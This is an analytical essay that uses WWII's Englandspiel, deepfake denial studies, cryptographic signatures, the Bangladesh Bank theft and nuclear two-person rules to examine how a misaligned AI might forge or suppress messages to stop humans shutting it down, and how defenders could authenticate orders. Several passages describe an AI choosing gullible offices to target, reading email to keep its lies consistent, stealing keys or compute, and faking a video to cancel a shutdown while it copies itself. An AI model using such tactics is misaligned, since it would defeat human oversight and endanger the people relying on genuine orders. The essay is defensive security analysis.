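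TracesOfWar's *England game* describes how the German deception began. Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, in November 1941. The Germans arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942. SOE had told its agents that after capture they could give up their code and even transmit for the enemy, provided they left out their security check, a deliberate error that would show London the agent was free. Lauwers's check was a mistake in every sixteenth letter, or a multiple of sixteen, and he had included it correctly in all 17 messages he sent before his arrest. He told the Germans instead that his check was to write "stip" or "step" for "stop".

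On 19 March Lauwers sent his first message under German direction, without his real security check. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, then received SOE's messages, and it noticed the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. According to van Rietschoten's *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* ("The chain reaction in the Englandspiel", 2011), SOE also thought that the intelligence in the messages could not have come from the Germans, and that a recent arms drop had succeeded, although a German informer had been standing in the field.

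SOE sent the next agent, Nol Baatsen, on 27 March. The informer met him with the correct password, and Dutch policemen working for the Germans arrested him. Hermann Giskes, the German officer who drafted the false messages, and Joseph Schreieder of the security police told Baatsen that London had betrayed him. He was so shocked that he described his mission and training at length. Interrogators told later prisoners the same story and mentioned details such as the colour of a classroom wall at their training school. Many prisoners concluded that the Germans already knew everything, so they talked.

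London even helped the Germans improve their forgeries. When they captured another operator, Han Jordaan, he withheld his security check. The Germans radioed London that Jordaan had recruited a new operator, and they omitted the check from the message. London replied that Jordaan should teach the newcomer to use it, and reminded him not to forget his own. Jordaan then had little choice but to give his check to Giskes.

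Lauwers said after the war that he had also slipped the letters "cau" and "ght" into his transmissions, and later the words "worked with Jerry". The young operators who took down "cau" and "ght" did not decode them, and the decoders probably ignored the meaningless letters in which he hid the second warning. Nobody can confirm his account, because the British burned the telegrams.

New agents brought new radios and codes, and the Germans eventually ran 18 radio lines by van Rietschoten's count. SOE used these lines to arrange its parachute drops, so the Germans chose the fields, provided the people who waited there, and collected 570 containers of supplies. By August 1943 they were holding 56 British-sent agents in a former seminary at Haaren, and most of these agents later died in German custody.

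Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, had become suspicious early in 1943. Rouse (1998), in *The lighter side of sabotage*, a review of Marks's memoir, reports that SOE could not decipher a fifth of the messages from its agents, but every message from the Netherlands was perfectly coded. Marks suspected that German experts were coding them in a quiet office. He sent a message so muddled that an ordinary agent would have had to ask London to repeat it, and no request came. His superiors were still unconvinced.

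Others noticed problems too. Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, who supplied Dutch agents to SOE, stopped doing so at the end of May 1943, partly because none of the leaders he summoned to London ever arrived. The Royal Air Force was losing more than 10% of its aircraft on these flights, compared with a normal 1–3%, and eventually suspended the flights. But SOE's Dutch section still trusted the network, and in October it sent two more men to meet a contact who was a German informer.

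At the end of August, two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped. They reached Switzerland in November and reported that the whole organisation was in German hands. Giskes had already radioed London that the two men had become German spies. When they reached Britain in February 1944, SOE arrested them, and they were not free until June.

By then London's messages to the captured radios had become "uniformly dull", according to Time's *Operation North Pole*. In February the Germans also captured documents that showed the British knew. On 1 April Giskes ended the operation with a mocking message to SOE's section chiefs, promising any future visitors the same reception as before.

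London seems more likely to have missed the forgery through incompetence than to have ignored it deliberately. Some writers believe that London knew all along and sacrificed the agents to deceive the Germans, in which case the episode would not show how long a forgery can go unnoticed. Van Rietschoten notes that the historian Jo Wolters found strong indications of a deliberate plan, but nobody has proved it, and Britain would have lost 12 aircraft and 83 airmen for no clear benefit. The Foreign Office admitted mistakes in 1949 but found no grounds for suspecting treachery, according to Hansard's *British Secret Service (Allegations)*. Incompetence is also easier to believe because similar German radio games lasted six months in Belgium and ten in France.

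### Why London explained the signs away

If just ten of the captured radios had each sent one message a week for a year, London would have received 520 forgeries. If each forgery had an independent 2% chance of being exposed, the chance that none would be exposed was less than one in 30,000. The Germans did not need that much luck because London's mistakes were connected. Its reasons for accepting one false message also applied to the next.

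Some of those reasons were sensible. Weak transmitters and bad weather garbled many honest messages, so a single missing check proved little. Suppose that an honest operator's check goes missing one time in ten, a captured operator's check is always missing, and one operator in ten has been captured. One missing check raises the chance of capture from 10% to about 53%, two raise it to 92%, and three to 99%. (These figures are invented, and a broken transmitter could make an honest operator's checks go missing repeatedly.) But TracesOfWar reports that SOE investigated each missing check separately and did not look for patterns over time. An office that works this way will estimate the chance of capture at 53% each time, however many checks are missing, and can find an innocent explanation for each one.

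SOE relied mainly on the content of messages, which Giskes could control. Each apparent success made the next message more believable. The people who received the warning signs were often not the ones making the decisions. De Bruijne got summaries of telegrams with the security checks removed, and may not have known what a security check was.

SOE also had a motive for not looking too closely at signs that its radios had been captured. Rouse argues that it feared for its survival, since much of the regular military distrusted it and MI6 might have taken it over. It had promised the chiefs of staff a large secret army in the Netherlands. Admitting that this army did not exist would have been very damaging, and more so with each agent it sent. Van der Mandele, an economist, suggests that psychologists would call the result "tunnel vision", and notes that other SOE sections were just as unresponsive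 to signs of captured radios.

Lauwers reasoned in a similar way. When SOE postponed the next agent and then dropped supplies without a transmitter, he took this as a sign that London had understood his warning and was deceiving the Germans in turn. This was one reason he kept transmitting.

MI6 did much better against the same opponents. When its captured operator Willem van der Reyden left out his security check, MI6 broke off contact immediately. The same kind of forgery could survive for months at SOE, so *p* depends heavily on who receives the message. An AI would benefit from targeting an office like SOE, which received many garbled messages, had a project to protect and habitually treated each anomaly as a separate fault. An emergency desk that receives a false all-clear has a different reason to believe it, since its staff can then go home.

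### Lies that have to agree

Giskes and Schreieder had to invent a resistance movement and keep its story consistent. In the summer of 1942 London ordered Taconis, who was already in prison, to attack a German naval radio station at Kootwijk. The Germans staged an attack with blank ammunition, reported that it had failed in a minefield, and put the story in the Dutch newspapers. London awarded Taconis a decoration, then asked for his supposed companion, "Fred", to come to England for sabotage training. Fred was a German informer, so the Germans eventually had to report his arrest in Paris.

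Another agent, Roelof Jongelie, refused to talk. The Germans worried that they would not understand an order meant for him, so they told London that he had concussion, then that he was recovering, and then that he had died. When London recalled George Jambroes, the intended leader of the secret army, they reported that he was indispensable, and later that he had been killed in a gunfight. They also reported that his successor had died before he could return. Each invented death solved an immediate problem, but the pattern became harder to explain as the deaths accumulated.

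The risk of detection grows quickly when recipients of falsified messages can talk to one another. Among *k* recipients, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs who could compare notes. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of finding a contradiction, the chance that at least one pair finds one is about 36% with 10 recipients and 85% with 20.

| Recipients | Pairs who can compare notes | Chance that some pair finds a contradiction |
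| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% |

Doubling the recipients from ten to twenty roughly quadruples the number of pairs of recipients. Even if everyone gets the same false message, it must match what each recipient can observe. A false report that a data centre has shut down may convince a ministry, but an operator standing among the machines can hear them running.

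Poor cooperation in London protected the Germans. SOE and MI6 disliked each other, and the Dutch services were often left out. The evidence that finally mattered was the air force's losses and the escapers' report, neither of which came through the captured radios. Even before the escape, Dourlein had tapped a warning in Morse code on the heating pipes of Haaren prison, and a chain of helpers carried it to a British vice-consul in Geneva.

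A modern AI could keep track of its lies far better than two German officers could. It could read the recipients' email to find out what they had told each other, and correct a story before anyone noticed a problem. But a laboratory and an emergency desk can call each other in seconds, whereas London in 1942 could not phone The Hague, and its news from the Netherlands was often more than a month old. Random call-back audits would make discovery even more likely. Twenty months is probably a poor guide to how long an AI could deceive an office that makes even occasional checks, though it does show that the warning signs alone may not be enough to expose a deception.

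### What people stop believing

Once people discover that a channel has carried forgeries, they have reason to doubt its genuine messages too. They may also doubt channels that the attacker never touched.

The Englandspiel did this kind of damage. After London warned the Dutch resistance about SOE's network, another escaped agent, Anthonius Wegner, could get little help, and the Germans recaptured him. Frans van Bilsen, who had sheltered Dourlein and Ubbink, was falsely suspected of working for the Germans, and members of a resistance group killed him. In September 1944, British airborne troops at Arnhem had orders not to cooperate with the Dutch resistance, which could have given them intelligence and communications they badly needed.

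An attacker can exploit this doubt by dismissing true evidence as fake, as Giskes did when he called the escapers German spies. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains their theory that false denials become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes are.

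*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the idea on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read a statement from the politician falsely calling the report misinformation. In one experiment with written reports, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In another, the share who believed the politician had made the remarks fell from 44% to 35% or 36%, depending on the wording of the denial. The earlier experiments, whose questions about belief were less clear, gave mixed results or found no effect.

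Schiff and colleagues found that denials mostly failed against video, improving support in only one of four comparisons. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result with 182 people recruited online in Germany. They showed genuine clips of two American politicians slurring their words, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), people who read the deepfake claim rated the two clips 5.2 and 4.1 on average, against 4.1 and 3.3 for those who read the apology. Some of this gap may come from the apology, which confirms that the video is real, whereas Schiff and colleagues compared denials with silence. The German participants were also less likely to have seen the clips before.

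Neither team found that a false denial directly reduced people's overall trust in the media. If officials reacted like the American readers, only about nine fewer people in every hundred would believe an engineer's written warning after a false denial. But the participants had merely read a politician's excuse. Officials who had just found forged orders in their own inboxes would have much better grounds for doubt, so the effect on them could be considerably larger.

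### Defeat or second success

Officials who found forgeries on a channel would probably not abandon it completely. If they did, the attacker would get much of the effect of a blackout without cutting anything. Suppose an emergency desk receives 200 messages a day and confirms each one with a six-minute phone call. That would take 20 hours of work a day, a serious burden for a small team but possible for a larger one. If only 20 of the messages ask someone to act or stand down, confirming just those would take two hours. These checks work only if the phone line is secure, and an attacker that had also corrupted the phones could do far more damage.

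Officials who discover a forged order also learn that they have an adversary, even if they cannot yet tell who it is, because a forged order almost never has an innocent cause. They usually cannot learn this from a blackout. The forgery may also reveal what the adversary wants. If a false message says that three data centres have shut down, for example, officials have good reason to send people there.

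The defenders can even use the corrupted channel themselves. Between the escapers' report and February 1944, London kept up contact with the captured radios while the Germans wondered how much it knew. Afterwards the British sent new agents, who parachuted in with no one waiting for them. The Independent's *Thursday Book* reports that Giskes's men still caught two, but this time London correctly understood the deliberate mistakes in the agents' messages. Knowing about the earlier deception allowed London to recognise a warning sign it had previously missed.

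Discovery is therefore usually a defeat for an AI that still needs people to believe its messages. It helps the AI mainly when people have no reliable way to tell genuine messages from false ones, or when it comes too late. In the earlier example of a model that finishes copying itself at 15:00, discovering a forgery at 16:00 is too late to stop the copying, and the confusion that follows gives the AI extra time.

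## Authenticating messages and orders

Officials who have found forgeries on a channel can keep using it if they can reliably tell which messages are genuine. They cannot do this by ear, because listeners accept most good voice clones. A digital signature replaces the listener's judgement with a calculation that a forger should be unable to complete. However, it proves only that a particular key signed a particular text.

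### How a digital signature works

The sender keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes a related number, the public key. To sign an order, software reduces the text to a short number, called a hash, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single letter. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software computes the hash of the text that arrived and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it.

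A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the hash of "shut down" is 5. The laboratory raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check the signature, the emergency desk raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the hash. If an AI changes the text to "all clear", which has a hash of 6, the old signature still gives 5, so the desk rejects the message.

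The AI could sign "all clear" if it knew the private key, and with numbers this small it could work the key out. The public number 33 is 3 × 11, and (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) is 20. The private key is 7, because multiplying 7 by the public exponent, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. So anyone who can factor the public number can forge signatures. Real RSA keys commonly use a number of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one with ordinary computers.

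The desk also has to know that the public key belongs to the laboratory. Websites solve this problem with certificates. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that a certificate authority signs the site's certificate, a higher authority signs that authority's certificate, and the chain ends at a root certificate that comes with the browser. An AI that stole one authority's key could issue itself a certificate in the laboratory's name. Public logs of certificates make such a theft hard to hide, provided someone reads them. A laboratory, an emergency desk and three data centres could avoid relying on certificate authorities by exchanging public keys in person.

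### Whether AI can break the mathematics

People have found only a handful of mathematical problems that can support this kind of scheme, and nobody has proved that any of them is hard. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that too few people have studied these problems for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist.

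Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that was under review as a possible US standard. Experts had scrutinized HAWK for two years without finding it. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked on the scheme for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Two copies of the model considered the key idea, and one rejected it too early while the other made it work.

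The idea was to use a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points on which its security rests, to shorten the search for the private key. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as people had thought.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not make any real message easier to forge. It also doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme being standardized, because Falcon relies on a different mathematical problem. Green was concerned because the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Many deployed schemes have had too little scrutiny, and AI can now provide a lot of it cheaply.

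AI contributed less to the factoring records of 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, and broke a record set in February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). That month Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, used Claude to help factor a slightly larger, 896-bit number. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and did not produce a faster method.

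Cryptographers measure strength in bits of security, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. In *New RSA number factored*, the mathematician John Cook estimates that RSA-260 has about 74 bits of security. The usual estimate for 2,048-bit RSA is 112 bits, so breaking it would take about 275 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-260.

Google DeepMind's agents found faster methods of attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys, which most users have retired. A Russian news report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) ("Outdated encryption cracked in seconds"), describes an attack that forges signatures without factoring the key. Signing software adds fixed data to a message to prevent forgery, but the agents showed that this protection fails if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Their attack improved on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600. It does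 not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more, but it could threaten industrial equipment that still accepts the shorter keys.

The most serious findings are still secret. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither the companies nor the agencies named the schemes in their statements.

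Outside experts mostly suspect elliptic-curve schemes with 256-bit keys, especially a curve called P-256. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the NSA had told operators to look for these smaller curves while still allowing RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that the agency already recommended those alternatives, so its list would have looked much the same without a new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers can use that word for a scheme that is merely weaker than they had believed.

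Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, calculates that one rumoured attack would reduce a 256-bit curve from 128 bits of security to about 85, making it roughly nine trillion times easier to break. The energy for the attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

| Signature scheme | Use at the end of 2026 | What AI research found | Effect on real messages |
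| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK | None | An attack that halves its effective key strength | None |
| RSA, 1,024-bit | Old equipment | Much cheaper forgery in some conditions | A further reason to replace it |
| RSA, 2,048-bit or more | Widespread | No faster attack made public | None known |
| Elliptic curves, 256-bit | Widespread | Possibly the undisclosed weakness | Unknown; browser makers are leaving P-256 |
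| ML-DSA | Early adoption | A quantum attack that helps only with impractically large keys | None |

Browser makers are acting without waiting for details. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. By Hurst's count, about a quarter of current web certificates depend on such an authority. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant quoted in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), sees no sign that the companies believe a practical break exists today.

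An ordinary website has little reason to worry about an attack costing $100 million. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system, and calls this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. A key that authenticates orders to shut down or restart data centres is such a target. A misaligned AI might also steal the computing power instead of paying for it, although defenders would have a good chance of noticing a theft that large.

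AI models inside two companies found these weaknesses before the public knew of any. If one of those models were the hostile AI, published attacks would be a poor guide to what it could do. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings, but this helps only if the restrictions also work against the models.

The agencies propose moving quickly to newer schemes, mainly ML-DSA for signatures, which the undisclosed findings do not affect. But Anthropic published a separate result on 30 November that lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice behind ML-DSA. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a group of more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the result and recommend continuing the move, preferably with hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. An emergency desk could require two signatures of different kinds on every order,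 so that a forger would have to break both.

### A tag that needs no unproven assumption

For the few messages that matter most, the sender and recipient can do without hard problems altogether. They meet beforehand and choose a prime number *p*, which need not be secret, and two secret random numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1. When the sender later needs to send a message, written as a number *m* below *p*, the sender attaches the tag

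*t* = *a* · *m* + *b* (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. The recipient does the same calculation and accepts the message only if the tags match.

In an example with *p* = 101, *a* = 37 and *b* = 58, message 12 means "shut down" and message 13 means "all clear". For "shut down", 37 × 12 + 58 is 502, which leaves a remainder of 98 when divided by 101, so the laboratory sends message 12 with the tag 98.

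An AI that intercepts this wants to send 13 instead. It knows that 12*a* + *b* leaves a remainder of 98, but this does not tell it *a*. For each of the 101 possible values of *a*, exactly one value of *b* fits, and all 101 pairs are equally likely. The correct tag for 13 is 98 + *a* (mod 101), so each possible *a* leads to a different tag. The AI can only guess, with a chance of 1 in 101, or about 1%. (The right answer is 34.)

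With a 128-bit prime, the chance that one attempt succeeds is 1/*p*, which is less than one in 10³⁸. A faster computer or a mathematical breakthrough would not improve that chance, because the intercepted message contains no further information about the right tag. Repeated guesses do raise the overall chance of success, so with a small prime the desk would have to stop after a few failures. With a 128-bit prime, even a billion billion guesses would almost certainly fail.

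**Each secret pair is secure for only one message.** Suppose the laboratory also used 37 and 58 to send a genuine message, 13, with the tag 34. The AI could subtract one equation from the other to find *a*, since 34 − 98 is −64, which is the same as 37 (mod 101). It could then work out *b* and forge any message until the laboratory changed the pair.

Storing enough pairs is easy. With a 128-bit prime, each pair takes 32 bytes, so the hourly test messages described earlier would use about 280 kilobytes a year. Distributing the pairs is harder because every two correspondents need their own supply. Somebody has to carry it to them, and neither side may keep it on a machine that the AI can read. The numbers must also be truly random, or the AI might predict them.

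One-time tags are also weaker than signatures because both sides know the same secret, so either of them could have made the tag. If a ministry showed a data centre a tagged order supposedly from the laboratory, the data centre could not tell whether the ministry had invented it. Lamport and colleagues' procedure for exposing a traitorous commander depends on signatures that everyone can check. One-time tags therefore suit a direct line between two parties who trust each other, such as the laboratory and the emergency desk.

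### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on an order shows that someone, or something, with access to the key signed the text. The key holder may have signed under threat. An agreed distress signal can reveal this, but only if the recipient pays attention to it, which SOE did not do with its agents' security checks.

The computer an officer uses to sign orders may also be compromised. The officer could read "shut down all three sites" on the screen and press "sign" while malware passes "shut down site one" to the signing software. Keeping the key on a separate chip stops the AI from copying the key, but the infected computer can still send the chip the wrong text to sign. A signing device with its own small screen is safer because the officer can read what the device is about to sign.

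A valid signature does not prevent an AI from holding a message back until it is too late, or guarantee that the content is true. For example, a power meter could sign every reading correctly while measuring the wrong cable.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank without breaking any cryptography. They had got into the bank's computers and obtained its credentials for SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment orders. On the evening of Thursday 4 February, after the bank had closed for its Friday and Saturday weekend, they sent 35 orders totaling $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its dollars.

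New York's systems received orders from the right bank with valid credentials. They first rejected the orders because some routing details were missing, so the thieves added the details and resent them. Five payments, totaling $101 million, then went through.

In Dhaka, the thieves' malware deleted records of the transfers and interfered with the printer that produced paper confirmations. Staff found the printer out of order on Friday and assumed it was an ordinary fault. By the time they had it working and could read New York's queries about the payments, the weekend had begun in New York. The following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the money had gone.

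| Orders | Amount | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held them for review |
| 1 | $20 million | A bank on the route queried it, and the money came back |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos |

Most of the remaining orders failed by chance. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and a US sanctions list included an Iran-linked company with "Jupiter" in its name, so the New York Fed looked more closely at the orders. The $20 million was meant for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the order misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked for an explanation. The Philippines later recovered and returned about $15 million of the $81 million.

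Stronger signatures would not have helped, because the thieves controlled the machine on which the bank approved its payments. The two checks that worked examined the content of the orders, and both succeeded for reasons the thieves had not foreseen. An AI would be unlikely to misspell "foundation", but it could still trigger something like the sanctions match, since it cannot know every rule that a distant recipient applies.

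The thieves also had to keep the bank ignorant for only a few days. They combined forged orders with withheld confirmations. If the confirmations had come through, staff might have raised the alarm on Friday morning. The broken printer was a small blackout, and staff assumed it was an ordinary fault, as people do with most outages.

### Limits on a superintelligence

Human thieves got this far, but even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, may not be able to get through every defence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for RAND. They accept that no defence is perfect, but hypothesise that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can use those limits to build safeguards that slow it down and expose it.

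In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, want to communicate while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept their message. If AIvan can find stored keys, Alice and Bob take the keys offline. They also add shielding that blocks stray radio signals and adopt post-quantum cryptography. If AIvan becomes even more capable, they fall back on a one-time pad, which hides a message by combining it with an equally long string of truly random symbols. AIvan cannot deduce these symbols for the same reason it cannot deduce *a* and *b*.

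A one-time pad keeps a message secret but does not prevent forgery. Suppose 1 means "shut down", 2 means "all clear", and the secret pad digit is 6. To order a shutdown, Alice adds 1 and 6 and sends 7. If AIvan guesses that the order is "shut down", it can change the 7 to an 8 without knowing the pad. Bob then subtracts 6 and reads 2, "all clear". Alice and Bob would also need a one-time tag to detect the change.

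AIvan could instead target the people who hold the secrets. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion may fail and each attempt risks detection. They would increase the risk of detection by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by splitting a secret among them.

The risk of detection helps more when people report what happens. Suppose an AI approaches staff one at a time, 10% of them do what it asks, and half of those who refuse report it. The AI then has a 10 in 55 chance, or about 18%, of finding someone who complies before anyone reports it. If only one refuser in twenty reports it, the chance rises to about 69%. These figures are invented, but the second case may be closer to normal office life.

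Critics object that human attackers have already beaten many of the listed safeguards. The Stuxnet malware reached machines with no internet connection in an Iranian nuclear plant. Shielding can't stop someone from carrying a secret out of the room, and cryptography fails if an employee hands over the key. If people can get past these safeguards, a superintelligence presumably could too.

The objection is right about how institutions behave, and the theft from Bangladesh Bank supports it. But the objection does not refute the claim about mathematical limits, because none of these attacks involved guessing a truly random number. A one-time tag would force an AI to attack the devices or people at the ends of the line, where most successful attacks already happen. This helps the defender, who can guard two rooms more easily than every cable and exchange between them. However, the tag gives no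 reason to think a ministry with ordinary security would keep a superintelligence out.

### A genuine order for a false reason

An attacker may be able to deceive the person who gives an order instead of tampering with the order itself. In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) considers how a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy's first strike was under way. The leader might then order a real counterattack. Every signature on that order would be valid, the key holder would have signed willingly, and the devices could be working perfectly.

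Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of a deepfake, and a leader would normally have other evidence, such as radar and satellite data. Dumbacher worries about those sources too, because an AI-supported intelligence system could raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation. A forged video would be far more convincing if the warning system appeared to confirm it.

The same approach could stop people from containing an AI. Suppose a minister is about to approve the shutdown of three data centres, and sees a convincing fake video in which the laboratory's director admits to inventing the emergency. The minister cancels the order and signs the cancellation with the correct key. The data centres verify the signature and keep running. They have no forgery to detect, because the only false message went to the minister. Authentication would have helped only if the minister had demanded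 it for the video too, and people rarely ask for a signature on evidence that reaches them through the news or a trusted aide.

Dumbacher wants governments to keep humans in control of early-warning systems as well as launch decisions. This protects against a machine acting on its own mistake, but less well against a deepfake, which is meant to deceive the human. The essay's main example of good human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. He could not prove this from his screen, but he doubted the warning partly because it showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds.

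## Two-person rules and checks through a separate channel

Another officer in Petrov's position might have believed the screen and reported an attack. An organisation can depend less on one person's judgement by requiring two authorised people to approve an action, or by confirming orders through a second channel. Both defences rely on independence, because a second person or channel adds protection only if it can be right when the first is wrong.

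### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a data centre requires two managers to approve any order to shut down or restart machines, and a good forgery would fool each of them one time in five. If they judge independently, the chance that it fools both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both rely on the same dashboard and an AI has falsified it, whatever fools one also fools the other, so the chance stays at 20%.

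Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. If a forgery fools each reviewer with chance *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always err together), the chance that it fools both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The managers would have this correlation if they relied on the same source for half of all orders, where the figure is 20%, and judged the other half separately, where it is 4%, for an average of 12%.

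| Reviewers who must approve | Always independent | Same source half the time | Always the same source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the third column, adding reviewers soon stops helping. Even a hundred managers would approve 10% of forgeries, because half the time they would all be reading the same false information. Two managers who shared a source for only a quarter of orders would approve 8%. Giving the second manager a separate source therefore stops more forgeries than hiring a third.

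Two people can rely on the same source without realising it, as Fideuram's chairman and head of treasury did when the same fraudsters contacted both. A second approval that arrives as a message is even weaker, because an AI could invent the second endorser.

### The American nuclear rules

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook from 2020, describes how the United States controls its nuclear weapons. The aim, which insiders call the "always/never rule", is for a weapon to always work when the president has authorised its use and never detonate otherwise.

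One safeguard is a two-person rule, which requires at least two screened and trained people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action, and act immediately to stop a wrong step. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives the purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". According to *Two-man rule*, missile silo crews launch by turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

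Some rules restrict who may work together or which jobs one person may do. Under the Air Force instruction, a guard who controls entry to a restricted zone cannot form a team with somebody inside it, and two people with only interim certification cannot form a team with each other. People who store tamper-evident seals may not install them. A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about the weapons' vulnerabilities, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. These restrictions probably exist to keep teammates from sharing a weakness, and to keep any one person from having both the knowledge and the opportunity to misuse a weapon.

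Engineers apply the same principle inside the weapon. Each weapon typically contains two "stronglinks", switches that open only for a particular pattern of electrical pulses. The two patterns differ, so a flaw that defeats one switch should leave the other working. The weapon cannot store one of the patterns, and a person has to enter it.

The two-person rule alone would not stop a forged order, because two honest officers might both believe it, so codes are also required. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly printed on a card called the "biscuit". Missile, submarine and bomber crews need a further code, which is sent to them from outside only after the president has authorised an attack. Someone with a perfect copy of the president's voice would still need both codes, and a crew that agreed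 among themselves to launch would still need theirs.

Neither safeguard tests whether the president is right. The president needs no one's agreement to order a launch. Military leaders would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. They could question the order's legality but not overrule it. In a radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes the secretary of defence as "passive" and a launch order as about the length of a tweet. Two officers who received such an order would have no separate evidence about whether an enemy had attacked, so they could not correct a president deceived by a deepfake.

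More advisers would help only if they had different information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. The same information would probably reach the president's advisers, so five advisers might be much less independent than they looked.

There may also be no time for another approval. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people who accept that the president may have to retaliate without another approval still want the president to consult Congress before using nuclear weapons first, when no missiles are in the air. Shutting down an AI will usually be closer to a first-use decision,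 with hours available rather than minutes.

### Calling back

Out-of-band verification uses a second channel instead of a second approver. In CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026), Raul Liive, a deepfake expert at the identity-checking company Veriff, gives the basic method, which is to hang up and then call the person on the number you already have, or contact them some other way.

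The recipient of a message has to start the check. Arup's employee looked for confirmation on a call that the criminals had arranged. If the recipient instead hangs up and dials a known number, the forger has to intercept a call whose time and route the forger did not choose.

The number must also come from somewhere the forger could not change. Someone who forges an email can put their own number at the bottom. The staff directory is better, but an AI with access to the office network could have edited the entry weeks earlier. A paper card that the two officials exchanged in person avoids both problems until one of them changes jobs and sends out a new number. Staff should check that message as carefully as a shutdown order, because a false number would send every later call-back to the forger.

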